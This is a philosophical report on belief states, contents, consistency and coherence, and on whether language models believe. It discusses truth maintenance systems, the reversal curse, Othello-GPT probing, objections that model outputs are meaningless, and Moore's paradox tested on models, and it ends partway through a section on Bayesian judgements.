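# Consistency and coherence in the beliefs of computational systems, and whether language models believe

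## Believing, what is believed, and how a language model works

Philosophers use "believe" to mean "take to be true". The noun "belief" can mean either the state a believer is in or what the believer takes to be true. If Ann and Bo both believe that the shop is shut, there are two belief states but only one thing that they believe.

The difference matters for computer systems, especially language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can produce the sentence "The shop is shut" in one conversation and "The shop is open" in another, about the same shop at the same time. These sentences contradict each other, but the model has contradictory beliefs only if it is in states that have those contents and being in those states amounts to believing.

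### Belief states and their contents

Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, separates the two senses of "belief" with an example. He believes that it is sunny outside, so he decides not to wear a coat. His believing this is a *belief state*, and it plays a part in his decision. The *content* of that state, that it is sunny, is what is true.

A belief state begins at some point, has effects, and can end. At noon Ann reads a shop's sign and comes to believe that the shop is shut, so she goes home without bread. In the evening a neighbour tells her that the sign was a mistake, and her belief ends. A belief state can also last while the believer thinks about other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a ten-year-old daughter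 during a video about molluscs. Kai's belief lasted through those days and helped to cause the remark.

The content of a belief is true or false and has logical consequences. For example, if the shop is shut, it is not open. Unlike a belief state, a content has no history. The standard name for such a content, whatever sentence expresses it, is *proposition*. Galileo believed that the earth moves and might have said so in Italian. An English speaker who believes it today believes the same proposition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. The logician Gottlob Frege held that propositions are abstract objects outside space and time. If he was right, then on the usual assumption that only concrete things have effects, propositions cause nothing, whereas most philosophers of mind think that belief states cause actions.

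The same state can also have different contents. Brown discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man has pains in his thigh and accepts the sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh". He seems to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he is wrong, because arthritis cannot occur there. Now imagine the same man, with the same history and the same brain, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. There he accepts the same sentence but believes something else, and he is right, because a rheumatoid ailment is causing his pains. Brown concludes that facts about the believer alone do not determine what he believes.

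Kent Bach disputes this conclusion. He holds that the man never had a belief about arthritis, because the man attached some other concept to the word. Brown answers that the ordinary description of the man is hard to give up. Brown adds that Burge can produce similar cases for a very wide range of words, so Bach's reply would force us to withdraw much of what we say about people's beliefs. If Brown is right, an engineer who knew every number inside a machine might still not know what its states are about, or whether they are about anything.

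In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, Hacker denies both that believing is a mental state and that what we believe is a proposition. He takes mental states to be states of consciousness, such as cheerfulness or anxiety. These stop when a person falls asleep, but a belief held for twenty years does not stop every night. He adds that small children and higher animals believe that things are so, though only a language user can believe a proposition. The first objection concerns a narrow sense of "state". In this report, "belief state" means only a condition that a believer acquires, keeps for a time and can lose. Hacker accepts that people often acquire and lose beliefs in this way, though he would still refuse to call the condition a state or a disposition. He also grants that anyone who believes something is either right or wrong about it, which is most of what the notion of content is needed for.

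### Full belief, credence, consistency and coherence

*Full belief* is belief understood as all-or-nothing. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a person can believe a proposition, believe its negation, or suspend judgement. Ann has read the sign and fully believes that the shop is shut, while her sister, who has not been out, suspends judgement.

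*Credence* is degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the usual account, she should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. A high credence may not be the same as full belief. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may fully believe that her son is at school, even though her credence that he is there is well below 0.9999.

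A set of contents is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. Logicians make this exact by identifying a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. For example, if a shop is either open or shut and the weather is either wet or dry, there are four possibilities.

- "The shop is shut" is the set of two possibilities, shut-and-wet and shut-and-dry.
- "The shop is shut and it is wet" is the set that has only shut-and-wet in it. This set lies wholly inside the first, and so the proposition *entails* that the shop is shut.
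- "The shop is open" has no possibility in common with "The shop is shut", and so the two are inconsistent.

A set of propositions is consistent if at least one possibility belongs to all of them. That possibility need not be the actual one. "The shop is shut" and "It is wet" are consistent even on a dry day when the shop is open.

Checking contents two at a time does not always reveal an inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not.

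*Coherence* is broader than consistency. It is a property of a believer and concerns how the believer's states fit together, including credences, intentions and beliefs about the believer's own beliefs. Suppose someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bicycle now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. Her states do not fit together, even though she has not contradicted herself about any matter of fact.

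Credences are *probabilistically coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative, the credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it up. Credences in a proposition and its negation must therefore sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If she bets as her credences suggest, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will spend $105 and collect $100 either way. The sure loss shows that her credences are incoherent, but people do not always bet as their credences suggest. If she hated gambling and bought neither ticket, her credences would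 still be incoherent because they sum to 1.05.

You can judge whether beliefs are coherent without knowing which of them are true. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is wrong, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Similarly, a researcher testing a machine can find that two of its answers conflict without knowing which is correct.

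### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected units. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how such a network runs. Every connection has a numerical strength, its *weight*. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The numbers the network computes this way while processing a text are its *activations*. Researchers sometimes train a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to predict some property of the text from these activations.

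The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" may get the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the model receives at each step is its *context*. In a chat, the context normally includes the user's messages and what the model has written so far.

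A language model's weights, activations and context last for different lengths of time. After training, the weights stay the same across conversations. The model computes new activations for each text it processes. The context grows during a conversation, and a new conversation usually starts with a new context. Since a belief state begins, lasts and ends, anyone looking for belief states in a language model has to decide which of the three to look in.

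Developers set the weights in stages. In *pre-training*, an algorithm runs the network on a large body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the next token better. This produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further. They typically start with selected examples of prompts and good responses, then use people's rankings of different responses to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

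A trained model outputs only probabilities, so the program running it needs a rule for choosing a token. Suppose the model is asked whether a shop is shut, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. If the program always picks the most likely token, the answer is "yes" every time. If the program uses *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and about four answers in ten are "no". A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to about 0.69.

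Sampling can therefore give contradictory answers to the same question even though the weights, the context and the probabilities stay the same. If the most likely token were always picked instead, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 would answer "yes" every time, and its answers would look as settled as those of a model that gave it 0.99.

The 0.6 is the probability of a token, not the model's credence that the shop is shut, because credence is an attitude to a proposition. "Yes", "Indeed" and "It is" can all express the same answer, but the model gives a separate probability to the first token of each. Keeling and Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, doubt that anyone can derive credences from token probabilities.

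### Checking contents and finding a believer

A researcher can list the contents of a language model by writing down what the sentences in its answers mean, by taking the propositions to which it gives a high probability under some method of questioning, or by using a probe to sort statements by whether the model's activations represent them as true or false. A logician can then ask whether everything on the list could be true together. Whether the model believes what is on the list is a separate question, since the statements in a library's books can also be checked for consistency, although the library doesn't believe them.

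*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* is a forum post about a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It says that asking what GPT-3 believes is a category error, like asking what a library believes. A library can hold books by different authors that contradict each other without being faulty, because its job is to store them.

Suppose two histories in the library give different years for the same battle. Each historian may have believed the year they gave, but the library believes neither. If the librarians removed books until no contradictions remained, the contents of the shelves would be consistent, but the library would still believe nothing. No state of the building has the date of the battle as its content and leads the library to act on it, in the way that Ann's belief about the shop led her home. A librarian who reads one of the histories and then corrects a visitor about the date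 does have such a state.

A language model is less like a library than the post suggests. It memorises some passages of its training text word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that it also produces text that the training material does not contain. Its activations, unlike an unopened book, affect its output. Whether these differences are enough for belief depends on what belief requires, which philosophers dispute.

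One commenter under the post objected that people rarely notice their own contradictions either, yet we still say they have beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that GPT-3 has no beliefs because it contradicts itself. It doesn't apply to the library, which gained no beliefs when the librarians removed its contradictions.

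## How one state of a machine can contradict another

### Why physical states do not conflict by themselves

A shop's computer has two memory cells. The till program sets the first cell to 5 volts to record that the shop is shut, and the website program sets the second cell to 5 volts to record that the shop is open. If both cells are at 5 volts at the same time, the computer's records contradict each other, although an engineer who measured the cells would find nothing wrong with either.

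The contradiction comes from what the cells record, and the argument for this has four steps.

1. Things are inconsistent if they could not all be true together, so only things that can be true or false can be inconsistent.
2. A voltage, or a list of numbers such as a language model's activations, is neither true nor false when we describe it physically.
3. Two states of a machine, described physically, are therefore never inconsistent.
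4. If one state contradicts another, it does so because the states have contents and those contents are inconsistent.

The statements "The first cell is at 5 volts" and "The first cell is at 0 volts" are inconsistent because they cannot both be true at the same moment. But the inconsistency is between an engineer's statements about the cell, since the cell's voltage itself cannot be false.

Physical states can exclude each other without contradicting each other. An electric sign that shows one message at a time cannot show "Shut" and "Cash only" together, though both messages could be true. Conversely, two memory cells can both be at 5 volts when one represents that the shop is open and the other that it is shut. A machine can therefore hold two states with contradictory contents, though at most one of those contents is true. If the programmers had used the second cell for the café next door,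 the same voltages would not involve a contradiction.

### A database that contradicts itself

Suppose a database stores three sentences: "All birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly". Any two of them could be true together, but all three could not.

- "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" are both true if Tweety is a canary in a world without flightless birds.
- "All birds fly" and "Tweety does not fly" are both true in that world if Tweety is a cat.
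- "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly" are both true if Tweety is a penguin.

No possibility makes all three true, so a program that compared the sentences two at a time would miss the problem. A better checker works on the whole set, in a logical notation:

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))

Bird(tweety)

¬Flies(tweety)

The first line means that for every x, if x is a bird, then x flies. The sign ¬ means "not". The program replaces x with "tweety" in the first line and gets Bird(tweety) → Flies(tweety). The second line matches the part before the arrow, so the program adds the part after the arrow, Flies(tweety), to its list. The third line is the same string with ¬ in front, so the program reports a contradiction.

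None of these steps uses any information about birds. The program would do the same with "All primes are odd", "2 is prime" and "2 is not odd". But whether the result is a contradiction depends on what the logical signs mean. If ¬ only marked the lines that a clerk had typed by hand, the database would contain "Tweety flies" and a note that a clerk had typed it, and these would not contradict each other. Logicians chose the rules so that, with the usual meanings of the signs, true sentences never lead to a false one. That is why a program that only compares characters can detect a conflict between the contents of sentences.

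The checker can also miss a contradiction. "Tweety is a penguin" and "Tweety is not a bird" cannot both be true, but the checker won't detect the contradiction unless somebody has added the rule that penguins are birds.

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that works alongside a reasoning program and records what each conclusion rests on. In the example, its record for "Tweety flies" lists "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". When that conclusion conflicts with "Tweety does not fly", the system can trace the conflict to the three stored sentences, and the reasoning program can withdraw one of them. Removing any one of the three restores consistency, so logic alone does not determine which to withdraw. Someone who knows about penguins would drop "All birds fly", while someone who suspects a typing error might drop "Tweety does not fly".

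Such systems can also handle rules with exceptions. Johan de Kleer explains in *An Assumption Based TMS* that they allow inferences of the form "unless there is evidence to the contrary, infer A". They remove a contradiction by adding a missing justification that blocks one of these inferences. If the rule about birds is "A bird flies unless there is reason to treat it as an exception", the system adds a reason to treat Tweety as an exception. "Tweety flies" then loses its support, and the system doesn't have to remove any stored sentence.

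De Kleer's own system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it follows from. It would record that the three original sentences together lead to a contradiction, and then avoid using all three at once. All three could remain in memory, and the program could still reason from any two.

Truth maintenance systems keep a database consistent, but they don't ensure that its contents are true. If Tweety is a penguin and a user withdraws "Tweety does not fly", the database becomes consistent but falsely implies that Tweety flies.

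### How finely to divide contents

Whether two states conflict also depends on what counts as the same content. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also treat a proposition as a set of possibilities, which they call possible worlds. On this view, two sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same content, even if they are worded differently.

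A case in Saul Kripke's paper *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) challenges this. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about London, concludes that it is pretty, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He comes to accept "London is not pretty", but he still accepts the French sentence because he doesn't realise that he is living in the city he calls "Londres".

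Kripke uses two ordinary principles: someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes what it expresses, and a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. By these principles, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. If the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, the two beliefs contradict each other, since no world belongs to both sets. Even if Pierre is an excellent logician, he cannot find his mistake by reasoning alone, because he lacks a fact about which city he is in.

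Frege's followers divide contents more finely. They hold that a name has a *sense*, a way of presenting the thing it names, and that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre. One presents London as a city he heard about in France, and the other presents it as the city where he lives. On this view, no one could show by logic alone that the contents of his two beliefs are contradictory. Kripke offered no solution, and thought that our usual ways of reporting beliefs might break down in such cases.

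The same thing happens in databases. Suppose one lists customer 1017 as alive and customer 2203 as dead, but they are the same man. A checker finds no contradiction until someone adds the line "1017 = 2203". Whether the database contradicted itself before then depends on whether a record is about the man or about the man under a particular customer number.

Each way of dividing contents has a problem. Every truth of arithmetic holds in all possible worlds, so if contents are sets of worlds, anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes every other truth of arithmetic. If contents are instead senses, and senses are divided too finely, hardly any two people will believe the same thing, and it becomes difficult to say how they could disagree.

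Stephen Stich argues in *A Content Theory of Belief* that there is no exact boundary to find. He thinks that when we say what someone believes, we compare that person's state with one we might be in, and that the comparison has degrees and changes with our interests. He imagines two quiz producers choosing a question for young Alice, who can repeat "E = mc²" but knows little physics. They may naturally say she knows that E = mc². If Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to deny that she knows it.

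According to Stich, two beliefs can be similar in how they interact with other states and behaviour, in the other beliefs that surround them, and in what they refer to. Pierre's French and English beliefs both refer to London, but the beliefs surrounding them are very different. On Stich's account, one could therefore call his beliefs contradictory when discussing London but not when discussing his reasoning.

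### "A is B" and "B is A"

Language models provide a case something like Pierre's. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They paraphrased each fact 30 times, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others, and then asked the models about each fact in both orders.

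The largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description when the description had come first in training. When the name had come first, it never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher a probability than a random one. The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerned facts stored in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

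"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in the same possible worlds. If contents are sets of worlds, a model cannot believe one without believing the other. Anyone who thinks the fine-tuned GPT-3 believed the first must either divide contents more finely than by sets of worlds, or say that the model had the belief but could use it only when a question began with the name. The model may also have believed neither and merely learned to continue one kind of sentence.

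The model contradicts itself if it names someone else as the composer, since the two answers cannot both be right, but not if it only fails to give the reverse answer.

Swapping A and B is a fair test only if the original sentence entails the swapped one, and "Every dog is a mammal" does not entail "Every mammal is a dog". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test with pairs of inverse relations, such as "is a parent of" and "is a child of". If A is a parent of B, then B is a child of A. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that models fail this test because of the order of the words in training, rather than because they have not learned how inverse relations work. When models were trained on facts in both orders, their accuracy was nearly the same in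 both directions.

Other changes to training also help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next one. On invented facts about celebrities, a small model called BERT-Large got 86.4% of reversals right, and Google's Gemma-3 4B got 45%. Models with ordinary next-word training stayed near zero. The improvement vanished when training never required models to predict the item that came first in the original sentence.

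Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the activations from which the successful models produced their answers. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference between two facts' activations could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The models seemed to have stored a fact and its reverse as two entries rather than as one that worked in both directions, though this test could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

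Two entries can have the same content. For example, a notebook might contain "The shop is shut" on one page and the French translation, "Le magasin est fermé", on another. So the experiment is evidence about how many states the model has, but we still need a theory of content to determine whether those states have the same content.

Reasoning before answering also helps, but as of April 2026 it had not removed the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and trained it to search its memory in writing. It became good at questions that required combining two facts, such as that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. On pure reversals, its first answer was still usually wrong, though it did better than a model without such reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts. It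 did much better when the facts were in the prompt.

In one successful case, the model was asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It wrote down one name after another, recalled the description that went with each, and rejected the names whose descriptions did not match. It was going from names to descriptions, the direction it had learned. Chaudhry and colleagues note that this method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers a description.

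### What gives a language model's states content

The sentences in the Tweety database have content because people wrote them in a notation whose meaning they had already agreed on. Nobody wrote sentences into a language model's weights, so if the model's states have content, it must come from something other than a programmer's convention.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something, and argue that language models meet them. They focus mainly on activations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board.

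**Information.** On informational accounts, a state represents something only if it carries information about it. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state s carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1.

Others require only that the state make p more probable. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried a great deal of information about the board.

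Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If one state made it certain that a square was black and another made it certain that the square was not black, the two states could never occur together. A theory that allows contradictory states therefore has to allow some of them to be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that Dretske allowed for error by holding that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning. After that period, the state can be wrong.

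The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a representation must affect what a system does. A successful probe does not establish this, because the activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from that list. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations that their probes had linked to a square's colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

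This experiment may also be an example of two states of one program contradicting each other. The moves in the model's context entail that a square is black, but the altered activations represent it as white. The model then predicts moves that fit the activations, including some that are illegal on the real board.

Fodor also wanted representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence that they do so in language models is mixed. When Li and colleagues left a quarter of Othello's openings out of training, Othello-GPT did equally well on them, but later researchers argued that it chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein count the reversal curse among the negative results.

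**Structure.** On structural accounts, the relations between a system's states must mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and a few examples that used only northerly and easterly directions. GPT-3 could then describe southerly and westerly positions, even when the experimenters rotated the grids, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to one another.

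Structure alone does not determine what a state is about. For example, a map that shows only distances fits a town and its mirror image equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and suggest that a full theory would combine structure with other conditions.

**Function.** On teleosemantic accounts, a state's content depends on what the state is for, which is usually whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to preserve it. Small, dark, moving objects trigger a certain state in toads, and toads with this state caught more flies. On versions of the theory that take the state's content to be food, a toad misrepresents a rolling pebble as food when the pebble triggers the state.

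Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as comparable to natural selection, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Natural selection works on random mutations, while the training algorithm calculates how to change the weights to reduce that error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, since either process can give a state a function.

A critic may answer that training gives a model only the function of predicting words. This is one form of the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of text without understanding them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. A model will continue a physics textbook better if it has states that represent the physics. This is plausible, but researchers have to show it for particular states. Othello-GPT is unusually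 easy to study because a list of 64 squares, each in one of three conditions, describes the whole position. There is no similar list of everything a chatbot might represent.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do have internal representations, while leaving open whether they have beliefs.

### The objection that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If they are right, "The shop is open" and "The shop is shut" do not contradict each other when a chatbot produces them.

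Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she has the animal in mind but the object is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention seems to determine what the word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have had a different meaning in some other language. The required intention can be implicit. Sita need not think about linguistic conventions, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

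They deny that a language model has even implicit intentions, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true only of the vector the model starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, each layer updates a token's vector using the tokens before it, so the activations for "bat" will differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. That difference may not amount to an intention, but the model still has the information that separates the two meanings.

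Other philosophers deny that such intentions are necessary. Mandelkern and Linzen consider Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has no other information about him. The name refers to him because she got it from a community that uses it for him. A language model also gets its words from such a community.

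Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, it would no longer refer to the mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that nobody has shown that a language model could not have it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of the information a model associates with the name, then on this theory the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. The example is effective against a theory in which the conversation has no role in fixing reference, but less effective if reference also depends on which person the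 conversation is about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a more general argument. A community could write the same sentences as English speakers but mean quite different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they infer that the outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But the man in Burge's thought experiment also had the same brain in both communities, and many philosophers conclude that he had different beliefs in each. If his community can help determine what his states are about, the same may be true of a model.

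Even if the objection succeeds, a researcher can still read two outputs as English and find that, on that reading, they could not both be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's output to a sentence-shaped trail that an ant has accidentally made in the sand, an example they adapt from Hilary Putnam. A passer-by can read the trail as English. Floridi and colleagues also treat interpretation as something the user does. They argue that models have no direct access to the world and rely on text to which human experience has already given meaning.

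Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, its internal states could still have content. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. We can doubt whether this person's sounds mean anything, but the person certainly has beliefs.

### The objection that any state could have any content

Putnam and John Searle raised a different worry, originally about computation. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A and B. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so over four moments it passes through physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we let A stand for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also passed through A, B, A and B. Putnam argued in 1988 that this method could match ordinary physical objects to any program of a certain simple kind. Searle said that the wall behind him was, in the same sense, running a word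 processor.

If we are equally free to choose what states mean, we can remove any contradiction by choosing another mapping, such as one on which the second cell in the shop's computer means that it is raining. We can also make a rock's states contradict each other, by letting r₁ mean that the shop is open and r₂ that it was shut at that same moment. There would then be no fact about whether a machine's states conflict.

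A common reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that a program also determines what would have happened with different inputs. The mapping for the rock covers only four past moments, so it can't be used to work out what the rock would have done if someone had typed a different letter. The mapping for Othello-GPT also has implications for what the model would do if its activations were different. Li and colleagues used it to choose which activations to change, and the model's moves changed as the mapping implied. A mapping invented afterwards to fit one game would not predict the effects of such changes.

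This reply rules out the rock, but it may leave more than one mapping. Suppose an electronic component's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the component computes "and". If "low" means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same component computes "or". Both mappings are correct for every input. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that the table for "and" could equally describe lights that are bright or dim. To choose between the mappings, we have to look beyond the component to what its designers wanted or what it is connected to. For a language model, we might look to its training and the source of its text.

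Some contradictions remain when the mapping changes. Suppose the component breaks, and its output is low although both inputs are high. If "high" means true, the inputs represent two statements as true, but the output represents "both are true" as false. If "low" means true, the inputs represent two statements as false, but the output represents "at least one is true" as true.

The same holds for any new mapping that exchanges possibilities one for one and applies the exchange to every state. Propositions that shared no possibility before the exchange share none after it. So a researcher could have good evidence that two of a model's states conflict without being sure what they are about. A mapping that changes the content of only one state can create or remove a contradiction, and the researcher would need to justify such a change by how the model works or where its states came from.

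## Incoherence without contradiction

A believer can be incoherent even when her beliefs could all be true. Some philosophers also think that a reasonable person can hold beliefs that could not all be true. If both claims are right, checking whether beliefs are consistent does not settle whether a person or a computational system is a coherent believer.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", even though the sentence could be true, because people forget where they have been. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could also be true. If it is raining while Ann sits behind drawn curtains with no opinion about the weather, her neighbour can correctly say, "It is raining, but Ann doesn't believe that it is." Ann can say the same about herself in the past tense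 the next day, but she can't sensibly say it at the time.

With B for "I believe that", Moore's sentence has the form

p ∧ ¬B(p)

Moore's explanation was that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it. In the second half of the sentence, the speaker denies what she implied by asserting the first. This explains why the sentence is odd to say, but Ann would still have a problem if she believed the whole sentence without saying it.

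1. Ann believes that it is raining and that she does not believe that it is raining.
2. Anyone who believes "A and B" believes A. Ann therefore believes that it is raining.
3. The second half of what she believes, that she does not believe that it is raining, is therefore false.

The content is consistent, since there are possibilities in which it is true. But Ann does not believe it in any of them.

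A variant of the sentence is "It is raining, but I believe that it is not". If Ann believes this, she believes that it is raining. If the second half is true, she also believes that it is not raining, so her beliefs contradict each other. If the second half is false, she is wrong about what she believes.

*What Moore's Paradox Is About* (de Almeida, 2001) argues that showing a Moorean belief refutes itself doesn't explain why nobody can rationally hold it. The paper proposes that other evidence always overrides a believer's evidence for a Moorean proposition. Take Ann and the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." If she opens the curtains and sees rain, she gains evidence for the first half, but she also gains evidence that she now believes it is raining, which counts against the second half.

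The philosophers Iskra Fileva and Linda Brakel argue that some Moorean positions are rational. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a woman on a glass skywalk. She has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but she still steps back and expects the glass to give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." If she doesn't believe it is safe, she has good evidence for her assertion but does not believe all of it. If she does believe it is safe and is merely frightened, the second half of her sentence is false. Either way, she does not have a true belief in the whole sentence.

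### How language models judge Moore's sentence

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They used eleven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning before the answer. For each of 200 everyday propositions, they wrote three sentences:

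- a coherent one, such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay"
- a Moorean one, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"
- a contradictory one, "The side gate is closed, but it isn't"

They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models answered "yes" most often for the coherent sentences, less often for the Moorean ones, and least often for the contradictions. The only exception was Claude Haiku when it used reasoning. People rank the sentences in the same order as most of the models did. Reasoning made every model family less likely to accept the Moorean sentences, but K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

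A model might have learned only that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the ending, or put another clause in the middle. No model family accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals. They also tested the original sentence in a new setting, where a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds, "but I don't believe that". Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the coherent sentence. The models' answers thus depended on whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them aloud.

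The next experiment tested whether the models reached these judgements by working out what a speaker would say. It used twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. In one set of questions, each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In another, it rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. By Bayes' rule, these two sets of ratings should be related:

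P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the last term is 0. Someone who hears the sentence should then rule that situation out, however common it is.

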